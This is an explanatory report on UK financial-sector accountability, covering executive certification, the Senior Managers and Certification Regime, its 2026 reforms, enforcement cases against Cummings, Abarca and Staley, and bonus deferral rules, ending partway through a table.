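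Section 404 did not take effect for larger companies until late 2004, so it can't have caused the earliest part of the decline, except by leading companies to prepare for it. But every company had to start signing at about the same time, so there is no similar group of non-signers to compare them with. The evidence is consistent with certification having made accounts somewhat more honest, but it does not show how much of the improvement was due to the signature.

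### Facts and judgements about risk

Requiring executives to sign a statement works best when the statement is either true or false at the time they sign. Lehman made such a statement about its available cash days before it failed. An executive who had certified it while knowing that much of the money was hard to use would have been in serious trouble.

Many of the important figures in a bank's accounts are judgements about the future. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of mortgages and its finance chief expects to lose 2% of them, so the accounts allow for $200 million of losses. Then a recession comes and the bank loses 8%, or $800 million. Her estimate was badly wrong, but her certification was false only if she didn't believe the figure or left out something whose omission made it misleading. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about what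 companies tell investors when they sell shares. British judges later took a similar approach to benchmark rates.

Asking executives to certify that their bank is safe would therefore achieve little. An optimistic executive could sign sincerely, and a cautious one would add so many qualifications that the statement meant nothing. Certifying facts about how they reached the judgement would be more useful, such as which tests the bank ran, what losses the tests predicted and whether the board saw the results before it approved the lending. An executive who lied about any of these could be caught. But if every statement was true and the board had approved the lending despite alarming results, there would be no false certification to punish, and somebody would have to judge the decision on its merits.

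## How the UK regime assigns responsibility to named people

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR, here "the UK regime") requires banks to name the person responsible for each part of the business and send the details to the regulators. This establishes in advance whose decision it was, which a regulator has to know before it can judge a banker's decision on its merits. The UK regime replaced the Approved Persons Regime, which was in force when HBOS failed.

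### One fine for the collapse of HBOS

In September 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, fined Peter Cummings £500,000 and banned him from senior posts in major financial firms. He had run HBOS's corporate lending division, which expanded quickly through large, risky loans, many tied to property. The FSA found that he had pushed for growth without adequate controls and kept lending as markets worsened.

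Cummings was the only executive the FSA punished over the bank's collapse. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found heavy losses in other divisions too. It put most of the blame on the chairman, Lord Stevenson, and two successive chief executives, James Crosby and Andy Hornby. The barrister Andrew Green, who reviewed the FSA's decisions in 2015, concluded that it should have investigated Hornby as well.

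Cummings was easier to pursue because he ran the division that made the loans. His superiors could say they had delegated the lending to him and relied on the risk department to check it. The old rules required firms to divide responsibilities clearly among their managers, but not to give the regulator a statement of what each manager was responsible for. The FSA therefore had to work that out afterwards and then prove personal fault. Still, the old rules allowed the FSA to investigate Hornby, so such statements would have solved only part of the problem.

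The old regime also spread the regulator's attention thinly by requiring approval for many traders and advisers as well as top managers. Under the current regime, the regulators approve senior managers and leave firms to vet most of the people below them.

### Roles, duties and documents

A senior management function is a role whose holder counts as a senior manager. In a bank, these roles include the chief executive, the finance chief, the heads of risk and internal audit, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. Most other non-executive directors do not count as senior managers.

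Banks organise themselves in different ways, so the list includes an "other overall responsibility" function for any area the other roles don't cover. The FCA expects the holder to be the most senior person reporting to the board on that area.

A prescribed responsibility is a duty that the regulators list and that the firm must give to a senior manager. A bank's list includes its defences against financial crime, its capital, its plan for surviving a crisis and its compliance with outsourcing rules. Some duties concern the regime itself. For example, one senior manager answers for whether the bank vets its other staff properly. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), when a firm chooses who should hold a duty, the main question is who is the most senior person managing that area. This makes it harder to give a duty to someone junior who would take the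 blame. Banks must also make a senior manager responsible for every significant activity not on the list.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which describes what that person is accountable for. The bank sends it to the regulators when it asks them to approve the manager, and sends a new version if the job changes significantly.

The management responsibilities map covers the whole firm and shows who the senior managers are, what each is responsible for, whom they report to and how the board's committees fit in. If the bank belongs to a larger group, the map also shows how the bank connects to the group. A bank or a regulator should be able to spot activities with no owner or with two by checking the statements against the map.

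### An example: a bank's computer outsourcing

Suppose a British bank hires a cloud computing company to run the computers that hold its customers' accounts. Outsourcing is on the list of prescribed responsibilities, so the bank has to make a senior manager responsible for it. It chooses the chief operations officer, who already manages the bank's technology. Her statement lists her responsibilities as selecting suppliers, monitoring their work and keeping the bank within the outsourcing rules. The map shows her reporting to the chief executive, with the supplier management team below her.

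A year later the computers fail and customers cannot reach their money for a week. The regulator can find her name on the map and ask what she did to check that the supplier was reliable, without first interviewing 20 people about who was in charge. Whether she acted well enough is a separate question that depends on what she did and what she knew at the time.

The allocation is less tidy when the bank breaks the project into tasks:

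| Task | Whose responsibility is it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the supplier and monitoring its work | Chief operations officer | One person answers |
| Testing whether accounts survive a breakdown | Chief operations officer and head of risk | Overlap |
| Deciding when to move customers to the new computers | A project director who is not a senior manager | Gap |
| Negotiating with the supplier | Chief operations officer on paper, the bank's foreign parent in practice | Responsibility without control |

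The two statements overlap because both mention resilience testing. Each manager may assume that the other is doing it, and after the failure each can say they assumed this. The bank could fix this by making the head of risk responsible for setting the standard and the chief operations officer for running the tests. Splitting a prescribed responsibility between people can cause the same problem, and in 2026 the FCA added guidance on when such a split is appropriate.

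The gap is more dangerous. The project director reports directly to the chief executive, and no one's statement covers the decision to switch over. The regulator could pursue the chief executive, who would reply that he had delegated the project to an expert. The FSA was in a similar position with HBOS. The bank should either add the decision to the chief operations officer's statement or make the project director a senior manager under the "other overall responsibility" function.

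The chief operations officer cannot supervise a contract that somebody at a parent company abroad controls. The regime has a function for managers elsewhere in a group who have significant influence over the British firm, so someone at the parent may need approval. The FCA and the PRA changed their approaches to this function in different ways in 2026. Some firms worried that the difference would cause confusion, but the FCA replied that the two regulators have different objectives and that their changes do not conflict.

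A map can also be complete and still wrong about where decisions are made. If the chief executive settles every important technology question in private, the chief operations officer will answer for choices she did not make. The documents narrow the search for the responsible person, but investigators still need emails, minutes and witnesses.

### Vetting senior managers

A firm must check that a candidate for a senior management function is fit and proper. It assesses their honesty, integrity and reputation, their competence, and their financial soundness. In a written answer in October 2026, a Treasury minister confirmed that regulators may take relevant criminal convictions into account (UK Parliament, *Financial Markets*, 2026). Regulators can also ban people who are not fit and proper from regulated work.

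The firm then applies to the regulators, who make their own assessment before the person can take the job permanently. They have three months by law to decide. The FCA's figures for a recent quarter show that it decided 99.7% of applications in that time and 94.7% within two months, which the government wants to make the legal deadline. Firms still complain about long forms and supporting documents of little value.

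Regulators can also approve someone for a limited period or with conditions. They seldom do, because under the current law they must first issue formal notices that can make it look as if something is wrong with the candidate. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to let firms apply for such an approval themselves, without the notices. A bank that needs an interim finance chief for nine months could then apply for a nine-month approval.

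If a senior manager leaves suddenly, someone can cover the job without approval under the 12-week rule. Before April 2026, the firm had to obtain approval for a replacement within those 12 weeks. It now has 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. If the regulator takes its full three months, an unapproved person could do the job for nearly six months. The FCA has extended the senior managers' conduct rules to these stand-ins, which removes some of the risk.

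### Certifying, disciplining and checking other staff

Certification covers people who are not senior managers but could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. Examples are financial advisers, some traders, and "material risk takers", whose decisions can seriously affect how much risk a bank runs. The firm, rather than the regulators, decides whether each person is fit and proper, issues a certificate and repeats the assessment every year.

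Certification gives a bank a regular reason to ask whether a trader is still suitable, and makes it hard for anyone to say afterwards that checking was someone else's job. It also takes a lot of work, and large firms told the Treasury they carry out thousands of assessments a year. Several respondents said the certificate had become a formality that added little to what they already recorded. A small minority thought certification reinforced personal accountability below the top level.

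Conduct rules apply to almost everyone in a firm, apart from ancillary staff such as cleaners and receptionists. Staff must act with integrity and with due skill and care, be open with regulators, treat customers fairly and observe proper standards in the markets. Further rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the law. They may delegate only to suitable people, and must oversee them. They must tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear.

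The rule on delegation addresses the excuse available to the people above Cummings, that they had delegated lending to him. A chief executive may still delegate lending to a division head, but must keep paying attention to it.

When a firm disciplines someone for breaking a conduct rule, it must notify the regulators. Many firms told the Treasury that the requirement led to reports about minor matters and that they did not know what the regulators did with the information.

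References between employers are meant to stop people from hiding past misconduct when they change jobs. A firm hiring a senior manager or certified employee must ask the person's employers from the past six years for a reference that includes any disciplinary action for breaking conduct rules. The old employer must correct the reference if it later discovers something serious. This works only if the old employer investigated, which it may not have done once the person had resigned.

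### From banks to almost every financial firm

The regime began with banks in March 2016. The government extended it to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later, though some deadlines for the newly covered firms ran until 2021. HM Treasury says it now covers almost all regulated firms, from international banks to small mortgage brokers.

The FCA sorts the firms that it alone regulates into three tiers, because a small firm such as a three-person broker does not need a map of its committees. Most firms are "core" and have fewer senior management functions and prescribed responsibilities than a bank. The largest and most complex are "enhanced" and must meet requirements closer to a bank's, including the map. "Limited scope" firms have the lightest rules.

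The FCA mostly uses financial measures, such as how much money a firm manages, to decide which firms are enhanced. In July 2026 it raised several of the thresholds by 30% to reflect inflation. Some firms had argued that the thresholds should depend on risk and complexity instead. That argument has some merit, because a small firm with a complicated business could do more harm than a large, simple one, but the FCA preferred measures that are clear and easy to apply consistently.

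Parliament also passed a law in 2023 that would allow the regime to cover stock exchanges and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee trades. The government has not brought that part into force and currently has no plans to do so. Supporters say that exchanges pose risks similar to those posed by firms already covered. Opponents say that staff at exchanges and clearing houses have little scope or incentive to take the kinds of risks bankers take, and that the rules would make recruitment harder.

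### The first round of reforms

The government and both regulators want to halve the burden the regime places on firms. They began reviewing the regime in December 2022, consulted on changes in July 2025 and published the first set of final rules on April 22, 2026. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) reports widespread support for streamlining the regime without undermining its benefits. The first phase of changes needed no new legislation. Most took effect on April 24 and the rest on July 10.

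| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records check on a candidate for senior manager | Valid for three months | Valid for six months, and not needed for a senior manager moving within the same firm or group |
| Unapproved cover for a senior manager | Approval needed within 12 weeks | Application needed within 12 weeks |
| Reporting changes to statements and maps | As they happened | Within six months, sending only the latest version |
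| Updating the public directory of staff | Seven working days | 20 working days for most details |
| Answering a request for a reference | Six weeks | Four weeks |
| Certifying one person for overlapping roles | Several certificates | Duplicates removed, about 15% of certified roles |

Most of these are sensible, minor administrative changes. For example, the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that a person certified as a material risk taker no longer needs a second certificate as a significant manager at the same firm. Firms can also certify people by email and combine certification with annual appraisals.

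The six-month allowance for statements is more questionable. Suppose the bank in the earlier example moves responsibility for outsourcing from its chief operations officer to its head of risk in January, and the computers fail in April. The regulators' copies may still name the chief operations officer. The bank must keep a full record of the changes, so the regulators can ask it who was responsible. But the statements are useful partly because regulators already have them when something goes wrong. Some firms themselves warned that statements and maps could become inconsistent.

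### Ending certification

The larger reforms need an Act of Parliament, because the existing law sets out much of the regime in detail. In its April 2026 decisions, the Treasury said it would:

- take certification, including the annual renewal, out of the statute;
- let regulators accept notification of some senior appointments instead of approving them in advance;
- repeal the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities;
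- repeal the duties to train staff in the conduct rules and to report breaches.

In each case the regulators could still impose requirements through their own rulebooks. The law firm HSF Kramer therefore pointed out that taking certification out of legislation did not mean taking it out of the regime. The Treasury said Parliament had put so much detail in the statute because confidence in financial regulators was low after the crisis. Moving that detail to the rulebooks makes the system easier to adapt, but also lets regulators weaken it later without another vote in Parliament.

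On October 22, 2026, the FCA and the PRA proposed how to use the new freedom. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the plans as support for economic growth and says that the number of roles facing enhanced checks will fall significantly. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), formal certification would end for about 139,000 people, who together perform some 261,000 certified functions. Firms would still have to make sure these staff were competent and suitable.

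Firms would also report fewer disciplinary cases to the regulators. For most staff below senior manager level, they would report only those that ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and would have up to 14 months to do so. Large firms and those supervised by both regulators could fill some senior management functions by vetting candidates themselves and then notifying the regulators.

The FCA estimates that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them. That implies a current cost of roughly £430 million a year. The savings would be about £1,650 per certified person if they all came from certification, but some will come from the other changes. Firms would spend £61.7 million on the transition.

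The FCA estimates a net benefit of £1.91 billion over ten years, in today's money. The annual savings over that period, discounted at the UK government's usual rate of 3.5% a year, come to about £1.98 billion, and subtracting the transition cost gives almost exactly the FCA's figure. The estimate therefore seems to include little or no allowance for losses that weaker checks might cause. Such losses are hard to predict, but a single serious scandal could cancel out several years of savings.

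Firms and others have until January 22, 2027 to respond. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and put them into effect in the second half, if Parliament passes the Financial Services and Markets Bill in time. The bill has passed the House of Lords and reached the Commons on September 15, 2026, where it remained in late November (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)). Some in the industry would like to move faster, including the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurance businesses at Lloyd's of London (Recamara (2026), *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*).

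### Warnings about weaker vetting

The plan to replace some approvals with notifications has attracted the sharpest criticism. Lawyers warned that it could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. A minority of respondents to the Treasury's consultation had also feared that firms would apply different standards, that a parent company might press its British subsidiary into an unsuitable appointment, and that regulators would know less about who was joining and leaving firms.

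The government responds that people appointed by notification will still be senior managers, subject to the same conduct rules and the duty of responsibility. Under that duty, regulators can punish a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in his or her area. Regulators will be able to intervene after an appointment if they have concerns, and to require advance approval at particular firms. The government also promised to time the change in the law on certification to fit the regulators' replacement rules, to avoid a gap.

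These safeguards are useful, but most operate after the person has started work. The FCA accepts that the proposals could raise risk by leaving regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. The power to require advance approval at particular firms would help only if regulators already knew which firms to worry about.

Suppose a division head resigns while her bank is investigating complaints that she hid losses, and the bank then drops the inquiry without disciplining her. FCA guidance from April 2026 clarifies that firms need not disclose an alleged breach of the conduct rules in a reference if no disciplinary action followed, although they must still disclose other information relevant to her fitness. If the old bank says nothing, her next employer may hire her in good faith. Today a regulator would review her application and might already have heard about the complaints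 from its supervisors. If her new employer only had to notify the regulator instead of seeking approval, she could start before any regulator had assessed her.

It is hard to say how often this would happen. The Treasury's consultation drew 58 responses, mostly from financial firms and their trade bodies, which bear the cost of the checks and so have good reason to want fewer of them. Their complaints about delay are also weaker now that the FCA decides nearly 95% of applications within two months. There is a stronger case for ending certificates that duplicate a firm's own records than for removing an independent check on senior appointments.

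## The duty of responsibility and how often it has been enforced

A regulator that knows which manager was in charge still has to show that the manager did the job badly. *Misconduct* (2020), the current text of section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, lets the FCA do this by showing that the person broke a conduct rule, was knowingly involved in a breach by the firm, or failed in the duty of responsibility. Section 66B gives the PRA matching powers.

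### What a regulator has to prove

The duty of responsibility applies only to senior managers. The regulator must prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the senior manager was responsible at the time for managing the activities in which the breach occurred;
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

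Suppose a tribunal finds that a bank's money-laundering checks were too weak. Under the FCA Handbook's *Deciding whether to take action*, that finding does not bind a senior manager who took no part in the case. The head of compliance, if not involved, can still argue that the checks were adequate, and the regulator would have to prove the bank's breach again. To decide whether a manager was responsible for the area where the breach occurred, the FCA considers how the firm worked in practice as well as the statement of responsibilities and the responsibilities map.

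Parliament originally wanted managers to prove the third point. In the 2013 version, in *Conduct of persons working in financial services sector*, a regulator had to establish only the first two. The manager was then guilty unless he or she could satisfy the regulator that the steps taken were reasonable. Industry lawyers had objected to this from the start.

The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop the reversed burden of proof. It was about to extend the UK regime from banks to the whole financial industry and wanted one duty that applied consistently to all senior managers, according to CMS Law-Now's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015). Parliament passed the change in May 2016, and the duty came into force on May 10, two months after the rest of the regime (FCA, *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*, 2017). The burden of proof is on the regulators, so no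 manager has had to prove his or her innocence under the duty.

The burden of proof matters most when records are poor, and makes no difference when emails or minutes settle the question. Suppose a head of lending says she warned her staff about a risky borrower in an unrecorded phone call, and the staff don't remember it. Under the 2013 version she would probably have lost, because she could not prove that the call took place, whereas under the current version the regulator has to show that it probably did not.

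### What counts as reasonable steps

The standard is what a competent senior manager would have done at the time, in that job and in all the circumstances. The FCA lists 18 considerations, which cover:

- how senior and how hands-on the job was, how large and complex the business was, how long the manager had been there, and whether the predecessor handed over properly;
- whether the manager weighed the available information with care and reached a reasonable conclusion, and what he or she knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns;
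- whether the manager dealt promptly with breaches that he or she knew about or should have known about;
- whether the manager delegated only when it was sensible, chose someone capable and kept supervising, with clear reporting lines and proper reviews of staff competence;
- whether the manager understood the business well enough, which includes asking for explanations, getting expert advice, assessing the risks of expansion and watching unusually profitable people and deals;
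- whether it was reasonable to take a decision as a group, and whether the manager studied the issue before taking part;
- whether the manager checked the area's controls on arrival, monitored them and put in place adequate systems for complying with the rules;
- whether the manager followed the law and the firm's own procedures, and arranged orderly handovers when people left, including his or her own.

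Several of these considerations respond to the excuses that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had heard. A manager who did not know about a problem may have failed by not asking, and one who went along with a committee's decision may have failed by not reading the papers. The list is less useful to a manager who wants to know in advance how much checking is enough, because the FCA does not rank the considerations and says the right steps vary from case to case.

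The duty overlaps heavily with the conduct rules for senior managers, especially the rule on keeping their part of the business within the law. The main difference is that the conduct rules cover the manager's own behaviour, so the regulator does not have to prove that the firm broke any requirement. A manager who ignores a dangerous gap in the bank's controls can break a conduct rule even if nothing goes wrong.

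To punish someone for breaking a conduct rule, the FCA must show "personal culpability", meaning that the person acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard. It will not discipline a senior manager just because something failed in their area. The FCA can bring a case under the duty of responsibility, the conduct rules or both. None of the cases below rests on the duty.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

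When the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, TSB still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. Sabadell wanted to move TSB's customers, about 5.2 million people, to a version of its own system. That October TSB hired Carlos Abarca from Sabadell as chief information officer to help lead the move. At Sabadell he had also run SABIS, the bank's Spanish computer services company. TSB hired SABIS to build and operate the new system.

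TSB's documents clearly defined Abarca's role. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the migration. He and another senior manager shared responsibility for complying with the PRA's outsourcing rules, and his share included the relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

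TSB had warnings well before the move. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no contracts. TSB moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each ran into problems. In October 2017 a report that Abarca had helped to write identified defects that testing had missed. The same month, the chief risk officer warned the board in a report that TSB still could not understand the risks of the full SABIS service. Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017 to the following spring, but the new plan soon fell behind as well.

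On April 5, 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the system would be ready. A few tests remained, and three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed they were ready. The fourth confirmed on April 10. All but one of these confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. A week later Abarca assured TSB's board in writing that SABIS was ready, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The memo recommending the move was 972 pages long, but the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

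TSB switched systems over the weekend of April 20 to 22. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile, telephone and branch banking all had failures. Returning to the Lloyds system was practically impossible. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England.

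The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) concluded that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter, which was partly a statement of "good intention or expectation". He had not obtained enough evidence of what SABIS and its suppliers had finished, or checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances. He had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early problems, and he had not asked for an updated letter before he reassured the board. The PRA found that he had broken the conduct rule on taking reasonable steps to comply with regulation, but did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

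Anyone who read the letter could see that some tests were unfinished, so the PRA's criticism of it does not depend much on hindsight. More checking might not have prevented the failure, though, which came mainly from problems with configuration, capacity and coding. The law firm Linklaters summed up the lesson as "trust" but "verify", and noted that the PRA had not explained how sharing the outsourcing duty with another manager affected Abarca's liability.

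The PRA based the fine on Abarca's income in the tax year before the breach ended:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income in 2017–18 | £777,357 |
| 15% of income, for the seriousness of the breach | £116,600 |
| Change for aggravating or mitigating factors | none |
| Increase for deterrence | none |
| 30% discount for settling early | −£34,980 |
| Fine | £81,620 |

Abarca's fine of £81,620 was about 38 days' pay. TSB was fined £48.65 million, nearly 600 times as much, with £29.75 million going to the FCA and £18.9 million to the PRA (Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023)). The ratio exaggerates the difference in severity, because TSB's Spanish owner bore the bank's fine, while Abarca could not lawfully pass his on to TSB or an insurer. Even so, his fine was modest for someone with his income, and the PRA imposed it almost five years after the migration.

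### The two cases against Jes Staley

Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, was the first senior manager to pay a fine under the UK regime. In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter raising concerns about its hiring, and Staley tried to find out who had written it. In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, but he kept his job. The PRA's half was £458,900 before a 30% discount for settling (PRA's *Final Notice* (2018)).

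The second case began in August 2019, when the FCA asked Barclays for written assurance about Staley's links with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had been arrested on sex trafficking charges. Barclays replied by letter in October that Staley had confirmed he did not have a close relationship with Epstein, and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". Staley had read and approved a near-final draft of the letter.

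A month later Staley's former employer, JPMorgan, told the FCA that it had found documents about the relationship. Emails among them showed that Staley had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The two had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015.

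In May 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to regulators' decisions. He argued that the letter was meant only to assure the FCA that he knew nothing of Epstein's crimes, not to define the two men's relationship, and that its wording should be read with that purpose in mind.

The Upper Tribunal rejected this in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025). It found that Staley knew both statements were inaccurate and might mislead the FCA. A person is reckless if he is aware of a risk and takes it unreasonably, and recklessness about the truth of a statement amounts to a lack of integrity even if he is not found to have been dishonest. Staley had therefore broken the rule on integrity, as well as the rules on being open with regulators and disclosing what they would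 reasonably expect to know.

The tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million, because Barclays had since cancelled deferred shares that the FCA had counted as part of his income. The FCA had objected that, under this approach, a trader who lost a bank £5 billion might face a smaller fine because they had forfeited a £1 million bonus. The tribunal replied that the FCA could raise a fine that would otherwise be too small to deter.

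Staley's defeat showed that the FCA could win a contested case against the head of a major bank, although the ruling came almost six years after the letter. The FCA had unusually good evidence, mostly emails that another bank had kept. Neither of his cases concerned how well he oversaw Barclays' lending, trading or controls.

### The numbers

The UK regime produced very few penalties in its first four and a half years. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers (FCA, 2020), and the only sanction was Staley's first fine. *Is the Senior Managers & Certification Regime 'fit for purpose'?* (Lawther, 2020) reported that another 21 were still open and 11 had closed without action. In the remaining case, the regulators had decided to fine and ban Stuart Forsyth, who ran a small insurer, but the Upper Tribunal later ruled in his favour. The FCA pointed out that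 the regime covered only 811 banks, building societies and credit unions until December 2018.

| Period | What the figures cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to September 2020 | 34 FCA investigations involving senior managers | One sanction, 21 still open |
| January 2022 to October 2024 | 30 completed FCA investigations into senior managers | Two penalties or censures, 28 closed without action |
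| October 2024 | Open FCA investigations into senior managers | 23 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | All FCA fines on individuals | 18 people, £7.0m |
| March 31, 2026 | All open FCA enforcement operations | 127, covering 218 individuals and 108 firms |

The last two rows include insider dealing, fraud and other misconduct by people who were never senior managers, so they are weak evidence about the UK regime itself. Fines on firms in 2025/26 came to £122 million, more than 17 times the total for individuals, according to the FCA.

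The number of investigations rose and then fell. A later count found 64 investigations and still only one sanction (Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*). In April 2022 the FCA had 47 senior managers under investigation (Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*). The FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024.

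### Dishonesty and failed oversight

In the best-known cases, regulators have usually punished senior managers for what they personally did or concealed, and seldom for how they supervised others.

| Senior manager | Year | Penalty | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, Barclays | 2018 | £642,430 | Careless response to a whistleblower's letter |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB | 2023 | £81,620 | Failed oversight of a supplier |
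| Kristo Käärmann, Wise | 2024 | £350,000 | Failure to tell the FCA about a tax penalty |
| Jes Staley, Barclays | 2025 | £1.1m and a ban | Recklessly misleading the FCA |

All four cases rest on the current conduct rules, and only Abarca's is mainly about oversight. Another prominent case, against the hedge fund founder Crispin Odey, also concerns integrity. It was still before the tribunal when the law firm Howard Kennedy reviewed the FCA's new investigations in its *FCA Enforcement Watch*.

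Many recent cases still depend partly on the older rules, because regulators have to judge conduct by the rules in force at the time and most firms other than banks joined the current regime only in December 2019. The FCA (2026) lists fines on 12 individuals between January and late August 2026. Five were for insider dealing or for misleading statements by listed companies, including three former executives of the construction company Carillion. The other seven people had broken rules on personal conduct:

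- Darren Reynolds and Demetrios Hadjigeorgiou, under the older rules only;
- Denisz Nagy, Sanjay Maraj and Frank Breuer, under both sets of rules;
- Paul Taylor and Esmeralda Toni, under the current rules only.

Six of the seven cases involved a lack of integrity. The exception was Hadjigeorgiou, who worked in pensions and had failed to take due care. The FCA's list does not show which of the seven were senior managers, but it has the same imbalance as the table above.

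The open cases in late 2024 were more varied. Of the 23 senior managers under investigation, the FCA recorded the main issue as honesty, integrity or reputation for seven, misleading statements for three and non-disclosure for one. It recorded "senior manager failings" for three and weak systems and controls for another three. So the FCA does investigate poor oversight, but few of those investigations have led to a penalty.

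### Why there are so few cases

Deterrence is the most favourable explanation for why so few senior managers have been punished, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because firms continue to break the rules and pay large fines. Bovill, the consultancy that obtained the early figures, rejected it in Financial Reporter's *FCA secures just one enforcement action under SMCR*, because the FCA was closing so many investigations without action. That objection is not conclusive, since an investigation may close because the manager did take reasonable steps.

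The fines are also a weak deterrent. Of the 30 investigations that the FCA completed between 2022 and 2024, two led to a sanction. If a manager under investigation had Abarca's income and faced those odds of a fine as large as his, the expected fine would be about £5,400, or two and a half days' pay. The stress, lost time and career damage would probably matter much more.

Delay explains much of the count in 2020, when most of the investigations were still open, but less of the later record, because by then 28 investigations had finished and produced nothing. Cases do take a long time, and 11 of the 26 regulatory operations that the FCA closed in 2025/26 had lasted more than five years. The FCA says it is speeding up, with ten operations between July 2024 and March 2026 reaching a public outcome within 16 months.

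The legal test better explains the shortage of oversight cases in particular. Before the UK regime began, the FSA tried to punish John Pottage, who ran UBS's British wealth management business, for failing to deal with weak controls quickly enough. A tribunal cleared him because it thought his actions "were reasonable steps", according to the judgment, which is excerpted in an article that Citibank hosts. The regulator has much the same burden under the current duty. Abarca settled, so no tribunal decided in his case how much checking the current rules require.

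The closure rates also suggest that senior managers are harder to punish than other targets. HSF Kramer (2024), the law firm that obtained the figures for 2022 to 2024, calculated that 93% of senior-manager cases had closed without action. Of all FCA operations that closed in 2024/25, 52% closed without action. The periods and units differ, but the gap is large. General delays or staff shortages are unlikely to have affected senior managers so much more than everyone else.

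Poor selection of cases is another likely cause. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, told a House of Lords committee in 2024 that its enforcement staff had been investigating "pretty much every case that comes in the door". Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that only a third of cases should end without action. The FCA has since cut its caseload and concentrated on its priorities. More than three-quarters of its enforcement work now concerns financial crime, which leaves less staff time for investigating managers who were careless but honest, as much because of the FCA's choices as because of a staff shortage.

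Some managers may resign before a regulator acts, and the regulator may decide that this is enough. Nobody appears to have counted these resignations, and they would not show up in the enforcement figures. A manager could instead give the FCA a formal undertaking, for example to stay out of senior jobs, but none of the investigations it closed between 2022 and 2024 ended in one. Resigning gives no legal protection, because the duty covers anyone who was a senior manager at the time of the breach. The FCA pursued Staley for nearly four years after he left Barclays in 2021.

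The regulators see the UK regime mainly as a supervisory tool and do not judge it by the number of fines. A supervisor who finds weak controls can go straight to the responsible manager, ask for a plan and a deadline, and require the manager to confirm in writing that the work is finished. The regulators used the regime this way in their 2018 settlement with Barclays, which for a time required the bank to report each year on how it handled whistleblowing, with personal attestations from the senior managers in charge.

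Supervision of this kind can fix a problem before customers lose money, which a fine five years later cannot. But it is hard for outsiders to assess because most of it happens in private. A formal restriction on a senior manager's approval, imposed without consent, would leave a public record, but the FCA imposed none in 2024/25 or 2025/26. Its Handbook still calls disciplinary action against senior managers and other individuals "one of the FCA's key tools" for deterring breaches. A manager is more likely to take a supervisor's request seriously if ignoring it could lead to a penalty. Abarca's is still the clearest example of a penalty for poor oversight alone.

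## Bonuses that can be withheld or taken back

Carlos Abarca's fine for poor oversight at TSB came to about 38 days' pay. A bank can take far more from its own executives, because much of a senior banker's income is a bonus, and the bank can withhold part of it for years. The withheld money serves a similar purpose to the capital that partners once left in their firms. British rules require large banks to pay part of each senior banker's bonus late (deferral). When something goes wrong, the banks must cut unpaid bonuses (malus) and try to recover those already paid (clawback). American rules are narrower and mostly apply when a company has published false accounts.

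### A £2 million bonus, year by year

Suppose a large British bank awards its head of business lending, who is a senior manager, a £2 million bonus in March 2027 for her work in 2026. Under the current rules, in the PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration*, the bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest:

0.4 × £660,000 + 0.6 × £1,340,000 = £1,068,000.

The bank can pay the other £932,000 straight away. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, so that she loses money if the bank does badly. The bank may put most of the shares in the deferred part. If it pays the £932,000 in cash, the deferred part consists of £1 million of shares and £68,000 of cash.

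The bank must spread the deferred part of her bonus over at least four years and cannot pay it faster than in equal yearly instalments. She therefore gets £267,000 each March from 2028 to 2031, if the share price doesn't change. The last column of the table shows how much the bank would still have held under the rules before October 2025.

| Date | Paid so far | Still withheld | Still withheld under the old rules |
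|---|---|---|---|
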